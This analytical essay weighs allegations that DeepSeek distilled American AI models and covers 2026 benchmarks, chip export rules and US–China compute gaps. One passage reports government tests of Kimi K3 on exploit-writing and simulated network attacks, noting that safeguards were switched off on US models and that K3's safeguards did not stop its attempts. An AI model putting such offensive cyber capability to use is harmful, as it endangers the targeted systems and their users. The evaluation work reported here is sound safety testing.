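DeepSeek gave its main reply in the *Nature* paper. It said it had not deliberately included outputs from OpenAI's models in V3's pretraining data, but that some web pages it collected contained many answers written by those models. V3 might therefore have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek also told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

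The referees could not confirm this, because DeepSeek did not release its training data. In the *Nature* news story that *Scientific American* reprinted, Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works at the AI company Hugging Face, said he could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had not used OpenAI's examples. But he said results from other laboratories that had tried to repeat the work suggested that DeepSeek's method was good enough not to need those examples. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found DeepSeek's reply as convincing as any publication could make it.

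R1-Zero is the strongest support for Tunstall's view, because it nearly matched R1 in competition mathematics without any examples of reasoning to imitate. The same method improved a Qwen model that predated o1. These results show that a developer can produce this kind of reasoning without copying o1, but they don't rule out that DeepSeek consulted o1 while making R1.

Copied material could have entered R1 in more ways than R1-Zero, because DeepSeek also trained R1 on prepared examples, including some from V3's training data. The paper attributes these examples to DeepSeek's models and human annotators, except for some reused data whose original source it doesn't fully trace. It also describes DeepSeek using V3, not an OpenAI model, for the grading that OpenAI mentioned. V3 compared each pair of answers four times, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs to train the model that scored helpfulness.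 Both accounts could be accurate, because OpenAI did not say which DeepSeek model its tools had helped to train.

By DeepSeek's own account, R1 benefited indirectly from OpenAI's models through text on the web. DeepSeek employees probably also used those models directly for some of their work, given how specific OpenAI's claims were. It has not been proven that this direct use contributed much to R1's reasoning, and the results for R1-Zero suggest that it was not necessary.

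### What companies and officials said in 2026

OpenAI wrote to the House committee again on 12 February 2026. According to Defense One (2026), the company described "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", including by new and better disguised methods. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reported that OpenAI believed the copying had continued throughout the previous year, while DeepSeek prepared a new model. Most of this new evidence therefore concerned what DeepSeek did after R1.

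Eleven days later Anthropic published a more detailed accusation. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models through fraudulent accounts. It attributed just over 150,000 of the exchanges, about 1%, to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had traced those accounts to specific researchers, and that DeepSeek had used Claude to write out reasoning and to grade answers, much as OpenAI had alleged in 2025. The company did not publish the underlying records or the dates of DeepSeek's activity, and it did not mention R1.

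The 150,000 exchanges would be a substantial amount of data for fine-tuning but very little for pretraining. If each supplied one training example, they would equal about a fifth of the 800,000 examples in R1's main fine-tuning set. Even at 10,000 tokens each, they would total 1.5 billion tokens, about 0.01% of V3's pretraining data. A collection that size could help teach a model a particular skill, but a developer would need to pretrain a strong model first.

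In a memorandum to government departments on 23 April, White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign groups based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reported. He named no companies, but the next day the State Department named DeepSeek in a cable instructing diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026).

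The official finding most relevant to R1 is an advisory that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued on 8 September 2026. They accused DeepSeek of running organised campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies connected the activity with V3 and R1, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), but most of the American models they listed came out after R1. The Next Web gives rough figures for how much Moonshot and another company, Z.AI, had extracted, but none for DeepSeek.

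DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, after nearly two months of pretraining. Outputs the campaign collected in late 2024 could have been used in the last stages of V3's training or in R1's training examples, but they could hardly account for most of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain V3.

The agencies also objected that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure left out the cost of data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek had said from the start that the figure excluded earlier research on data. The outputs themselves would have cost little in any case. If DeepSeek had bought all 800,000 of R1's examples from o1, at 5,000 tokens each and OpenAI's price of $60 per million tokens, it would have paid $240,000, about 4% of that figure. Distillation would mainly have spared DeepSeek the far larger cost of developing o1.

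The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not allege that Beijing directed them. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies named in the advisory responded to requests for comment, The Next Web reported. China's Ministry of Commerce had already rejected a similar accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3 in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, arguing that distillation was common in both China and the United States.

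### If DeepSeek used smuggled chips

If DeepSeek used smuggled H100s, the blame for R1 would fall on the enforcement of the export controls rather than their design. If it used only lawful H800s, the fault lay with officials who took until October 2023 to ban a chip they had known for months was defeating the policy. Senators Warren and Hawley called DeepSeek "an export control failure" largely for that reason. Supporters of the controls can accept either explanation, because both are reasons for a stricter policy and neither implies that chips are unimportant.

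The chip allegations are a bigger problem for critics who say that scarcity made DeepSeek efficient. If DeepSeek could get plenty of H100s, it did not face the shortage that supposedly forced it to innovate. But the workarounds in V3 suggest that the shortage was real, at least for the main cluster. The allegations, if true, would give some support to critics who say that the controls don't work, since smuggling would be one more way for Chinese companies to get round them.

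Better enforcement might still not have prevented R1. Amodei valued 50,000 Hopper chips at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each, which makes V3's cluster of 2,048 worth about $41 million. He thought smugglers could hide up to $1 billion of trade. By his reasoning, the controls could stop Chinese companies from training much larger models, but probably not one of R1's size.

### If DeepSeek copied American models

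If R1's reasoning came largely from o1, the American lead would be safer in one respect, because DeepSeek would have had to wait for an American company to make the discovery first. Distilled models may also perform worse than the originals. Kratsios wrote, in a passage quoted by Asia Times, that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". DeepSeek's own experiments fit that claim, since the Qwen and Llama models it trained on R1's outputs did not match R1 in mathematics. But those models were also much smaller than R1, and a company can improve a copied model further with reinforcement learning.

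Copying would also make the American lead harder to extend. R1 came out 4.3 months after OpenAI first let customers use a version of o1. If DeepSeek needed that long to collect outputs and train on them, spending more on the next American model would not by itself lengthen the gap. OpenAI could gain time by withholding its best models, but it would then earn nothing from selling them.

CSIS compared the worst case to a drug industry without patents. Developing a typical new drug costs about $2.4 billion, and a rival can manufacture a copy for a tiny fraction of that. Patents let the inventor recover the development cost. AI companies are protected mainly by their terms of service, which they would struggle to enforce in a Chinese court. If rivals could always copy a new model cheaply, investors would have less reason to fund the next one.

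Anthropic argued that people were wrong to take rapid Chinese progress as proof that export controls had failed, because much of that progress came from American models. It added that large-scale copying requires advanced chips, so limiting the supply of chips also limits copying. The second point is only partly true, because distillation can replace some of the computing power that chip controls are meant to deny. In DeepSeek's own trials, distillation gave a small model better results than reinforcement learning did, with less compute. A government that wanted to protect the American lead would therefore have to restrict access to the models as well as the chips.

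## What later models, rules and chip supplies showed, 2025 to December 2026

Both readings of R1 rested partly on forecasts. Critics of the export controls expected Chinese developers to keep pace despite them, while supporters expected a chip shortage to slow those developers as AI became more expensive. By December 2026 there was almost two years of evidence, but the rules changed so often that neither side saw its preferred policy tried.

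### DeepSeek's growing lag in 2025

R1 had come within four months of o1, and DeepSeek did not get that close again in 2025. Epoch AI scores DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, at 144.6 on its capabilities index. A March version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.0 and OpenAI's o4-mini, from April, scored 144.9, so V3.2 was about eight months behind. The margin of error is roughly three points, so the true lag could be two or three months shorter or longer.

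Other Chinese developers did little better. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 in November. The American scores rose to 150.0 for GPT-5 in August and 154.0 for Gemini 3 Pro in November.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model so far but still trailed the leading American ones. It also noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models nearly as capable as China's best.

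Epoch AI estimated that Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, about as many as R1, yet the Kimi model outscored o1. Epoch AI's more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 16 times as high. These figures fit the supporters' view that better methods help everyone while extra chips keep the leaders ahead. But compute was not the only factor, since xAI's Grok 4 scored below GPT-5 even though Epoch AI thought it took seven or eight times as much compute to train.

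### The US government's test of DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released its next major model, V4 Pro, in April 2026. CAISI (2026) tested it on nine benchmarks and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5.

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing. It treated models as students and tasks as exam questions, gave each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and looked for the values that best explained which models solved which tasks. The probability that a model solves a task is:

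pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(δⱼ − θᵢ))

A model has a 50% chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which every 200 extra points triple the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a gap that multiplies the odds by about 13. On a task that GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of solving, V4 would have had about a 7% chance.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
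|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
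| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek's own tests gave a more flattering result. They put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls, and a finding that China is behind suits that department. But CAISI took some care to avoid bias by choosing its tests before it saw any results and reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. Its estimate of an eight-month lag depends more on its decision to give equal weight to mathematics, science, software, puzzles and cybersecurity. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one of the two science tests, so giving mathematics more weight would have shortened the lag.

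The price advantage that made R1 famous had also shrunk. R1 had cost a 27th as much as o1. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found V4 cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. V4's cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more.

### Kimi K3 and the cyber tests

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which alarmed investors much as R1 had. K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. According to scaling01, it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19.

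A week after the release, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which describes two tests of K3's ability to attack computer systems. In ExploitBench, a model receives 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser and tries to turn each into a working attack. The worst outcome for a victim is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

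The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and a human expert would need about 20 hours.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 (Chinese, earlier in 2026) | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
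| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack. The testers switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

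The two institutes did not estimate the lag in months. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, wrote in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that their results suggested a lag of about six months. Any estimate in months is rough because K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone.

Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the UK AI Security Institute had found a shrinking gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity during 2026. The institute had tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on short tasks at four levels of difficulty and on long attacks on simulated networks.

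### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the lag in 2026 ranged from about two to nine months, partly because of who chose the tests. A developer can report the benchmarks on which its model does well, and may have trained it, deliberately or not, on material similar to the published questions. V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by five points on the public SWE-bench Verified but by 16 on PortBench, which CAISI built and kept private.

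Tests that have become too easy also hide differences between models. On one mathematics test, V4 made four times as many mistakes as GPT-5.5, but their scores were only three points apart, at 96% and 99%.

Small differences in reliability matter more in practical work, because long tasks give a model many chances to fail. Suppose one model completes each step of a 32-step job 99% of the time and another 95%. If a single failed step ruins the job, the first model finishes about 73% of jobs and the second only 19%. Real agents can often recover from an error, so this example exaggerates the effect. The effect still helps explain why Chinese models look closer to the frontier on exam questions than on network attacks or large programming jobs.

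A lag in months also depends on how fast the leading models improve. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models, mostly Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. That implies the leaders had sped up to about 24 points a year. American reasoning models had earlier improved by about 14 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gap would have been a lag of almost seven months. The lead in months could therefore shrink while the gap in ability stayed much the same.

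Some measures give the gap as a percentage difference in performance. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a finding by Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, that Chinese models performed 6% worse than American ones in June 2026, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. A percentage like this depends on how hard the tests are and can't be converted into months.

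| Date of estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Chinese and American models since 2023, on Epoch AI's index | 7 months on average |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, on DeepSeek's choice of tests | About 2 months |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, on CAISI's tests | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Best open and best closed models, on Epoch AI's index | 4 months on average |
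| July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models in cybersecurity, as McGuire read the joint test | About 6 months |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and one closed American model, on an index called Progress Index v1 | 93 days |

The last figure comes from EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). It is the shortest recent estimate from outside a Chinese company, but it is based on matching one American model, which may not have been the best. On another index, K3.1 Pro was still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models.

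CAISI's estimate of eight months is the best one for V4, because CAISI used private tests and published its method. For Kimi, three to six months is a reasonable range, and the longer figure is more likely for difficult practical work. All these comparisons use released models, so they don't cover what companies in either country had but hadn't released.

### The chip rules after R1

The US government changed course several times:

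- April 2025: The government began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20, which stopped sales. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* described the H20 as one of the last legal channels for exporting AI hardware to China.
- May 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework.
- July 2025: The Trump administration agreed to let H20 sales resume. Jensen Huang had lobbied the president directly, according to City Journal.
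- December 2025: President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, under licence.
- 19 November 2026: A new rule required licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.
- 23 November 2026: The Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, on its Entity List, along with six other firms in Southeast Asia.

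Permission to sell did not always lead to sales. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* noted that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter ending in July 2025. GuruFocus reported that by September Beijing was advising Chinese companies to avoid the chip, and that Nvidia had shipped none although it held licences.

The November 2026 rule closed the largest legal gap, which had allowed Chinese companies to rent restricted chips abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the licence requirement applies once a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese companies with a total processing score above 12 million. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800.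 The limit therefore equals roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s would have scored almost three times the limit.

The rule also extended license requirements to all shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for companies headquartered in the United States. It formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Framework.

DeepSeek featured more in the politics around these rules than in the rules themselves. The House committee on China published its report on the company a week after the H20 decision, and the committee's chairman cited V3 in his letter of January 2026. But when the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the November rule, it named no Chinese developer and said only that remote computing in third countries should not become a way round the existing restrictions (BIS 2026). By then the most relevant accusation was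 against Moonshot. McGuire wrote that the White House had accused it of training K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

This history limits what the evidence can show about either policy. Amodei had asked for a ban on the H20 and strict enforcement. The ban lasted about three months, and the government later allowed a chip that calculates more than six times as fast. Huang had asked for freedom to sell but got it only in part, and by then Beijing was telling Chinese companies not to buy. Lennart Heim had already called enforcement of the controls "too little, too late" in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025). He still believed the controls had substantially slowed China, and argued that they affect a whole industry more easily than any single training run.

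### DeepSeek between Nvidia and Huawei

The smuggling allegations and the leaked minutes of Liang Wenfeng's investor meeting suggest that DeepSeek kept using Nvidia chips after R1, while also buying Huawei chips and making its software less dependent on Nvidia.

Running a model on Chinese chips is easier than training one on them. Epoch AI described the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. It expected Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips for at least a few years whenever they could get them.

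The strongest evidence that Chinese companies could train large models without Nvidia chips came from Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company. China AI Dispatch reported in July 2026 that Meituan no longer needed imported chips for large-scale pretraining. The company said it had trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* left open whether that claim was technically plausible. Even if the claim is accurate, it doesn't show that China could train a frontier model without Nvidia, because the number of parameters measures a model's size and not its ability.

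Huawei could not make enough AI chips to meet Chinese demand, so in September 2026 it shelved plans to sell them around the world, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Huang had warned that the controls would create a global competitor to Nvidia, and by 2026 Huawei had the customers to become one but too few chips.

American officials may also have underestimated Huawei. The Washington Examiner (2025) reported that a Commerce Department official put the company's 2025 capacity at 200,000 advanced AI chips, while other estimates were close to a million. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 older 910Bs by March 2026. CSIS had earlier estimated that Huawei had enough processors from Taiwan's TSMC for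 about 750,000 working 910Cs. If both estimates are right, most of the 910Cs sold could contain processors made in Taiwan, so the sales would be poor evidence of what China can manufacture itself.

### The Horinger data centre

Cottier and Bye, of Epoch AI, studied one of the largest Chinese AI data centres, which Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the researchers used the number and size of the cooling units in satellite photographs to estimate how much power each building could use. Blurred fans and water vapour indicated which buildings were running. The researchers then used Huawei's sales history to work out which chips were probably inside.

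They estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs were in operation. Since a 910C does about 76% of the work of an H100, the site has about as much compute as 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much, equivalent to 1.1 million H100s.

Horinger is nonetheless far larger than the cluster that produced R1. The reported training of V3 and R1 took 2.9 million GPU-hours in total. If Horinger's chips worked together as efficiently as DeepSeek's H800s, which is unlikely, the site could repeat that training in about a day and a half. No plausible export control could any longer deny China a model like R1. The controls could affect only much larger projects, where the American lead in computing power was wide and likely to last. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site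 will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 already had in 2026.

### The size of the compute gap

National estimates vary because they count different things.

| US advantage | Source | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | AI Futures Project | Total American and Chinese compute |
| About 7 times | Freedom Frequency | Total American and Chinese compute |
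| 9 times | Parrack | Total American and Chinese AI compute |
| 14 times | Cottier and Bye | Colossus 2 and Horinger |
| About 25 times | Somala and Bye | Computing power of the chips Nvidia and Huawei produce |

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) gives the last figure, 25, which is the largest because it leaves out the American chips that Chinese companies own or rent. The national totals of 5 to 9, from AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, Freedom Frequency's *America and China* and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), are a better guide to what Chinese developers can use. The difference shows how much China still depended on American hardware.

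The controls explain only some of the gap. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively estimated that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without the controls. It also cited reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies. On those figures, American companies bought about 6.4 times as much compute (4 × 1.6), mostly because they spent more. The controls may have caused some of the low Chinese spending, since companies can't spend money on chips they can't buy. But Chinese companies also had less to spend. Brookings compared Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

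The lag of six to eight months is shorter than a sevenfold gap in compute might suggest. On Epoch AI's trend of a threefold gain each year, a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute would need about 21 months to match the leader's present model. The AI Futures Project attributes the shorter lag to both countries dividing their chips among many uses and companies, so that no American company puts the whole national advantage into one model. Published methods and distillation also help the followers.

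Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, thought the advantage in chips would matter more as AI improved. A country with more chips could run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, and could use more AI across its economy. Amodei had made the same argument in January 2025, and in late 2026 it was still mostly a prediction.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimated how the gap between the compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese companies would change under two policies. Under the lenient policy, Chinese companies could rent American chips through large American cloud companies. Under the strict one, the American government would block chip smuggling and remote access and withdraw the H200 licences.

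| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

These estimates allow a rough test of Huang's claim that controls backfire by encouraging Chinese chipmakers. If he was entirely right, strict controls would make Chinese chipmaking grow quickly and lenient ones would keep it slow. The gap in 2030 would then be fivefold under either policy, but the United States would have had a larger advantage in 2027 under strict controls. On these numbers, Huang's argument holds only if the priority is the period after 2030 or Nvidia's sales.

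The H200 licences could give China much more AI computing power. CFR calculated that three million H200s would provide more than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. They would have more than four times the combined power of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026.

### The forecasts against the results

| Forecast | Who made it | Result by December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
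| Reasoning models would soon cost too much for most companies | Amodei | Not borne out | Kimi K2 Thinking took about as much compute as R1, and the number of Chinese companies with strong models grew |
| The compute gap would widen | Supporters of the controls | Undecided | Estimates ranged from 5 to 9 times, with no comparable figure for January 2025 |
| AI smarter than almost all humans would arrive in 2026 or 2027 and need millions of chips | Amodei | Undecided | A year remained, and Rhodium Group judged that AI could not yet build its successors without human help |
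| The controls would bite harder as old chips aged | Foundation for American Innovation | Undecided | The lag had not clearly grown, but Chinese companies could rent new American chips abroad |
| China would keep pace despite the controls | Critics of the controls | Borne out | Chinese models stayed within about eight months, partly by using American chips |
| The controls would speed China's self-reliance | Huang and Brookings | Undecided | Huawei sold all it could make, but Beijing was promoting Chinese chips anyway and developers still preferred Nvidia for training |

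Amodei's forecast about cost may have been more early than wrong. K3 was so large that it needed data-centre chips to run, and McGuire noted that Moonshot charged more for it than OpenAI and Anthropic did for some versions of their flagship models. Liang reportedly thought that even DeepSeek's new funding would not pay for a model large by American standards. Companies with budgets like R1's could still make useful reasoning models, but these were no longer close to the best.

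China's success in keeping pace also supports critics of the controls less than it seems to. McGuire thought Chinese developers had stayed six to eight months behind only by relying more on American technology. If the White House was right about K3, the model's training shows that the controls had gaps, not that a Chinese company could do without the chips.

The November 2026 rule should be a better test, because it removes the legal supply of rented chips. Eight days after the rule took effect, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and an American crackdown on distillation. Data centres that already served Chinese companies had 90 days to obtain a licence, until mid-February 2027, so any effect on new models would appear later that year at the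 earliest.
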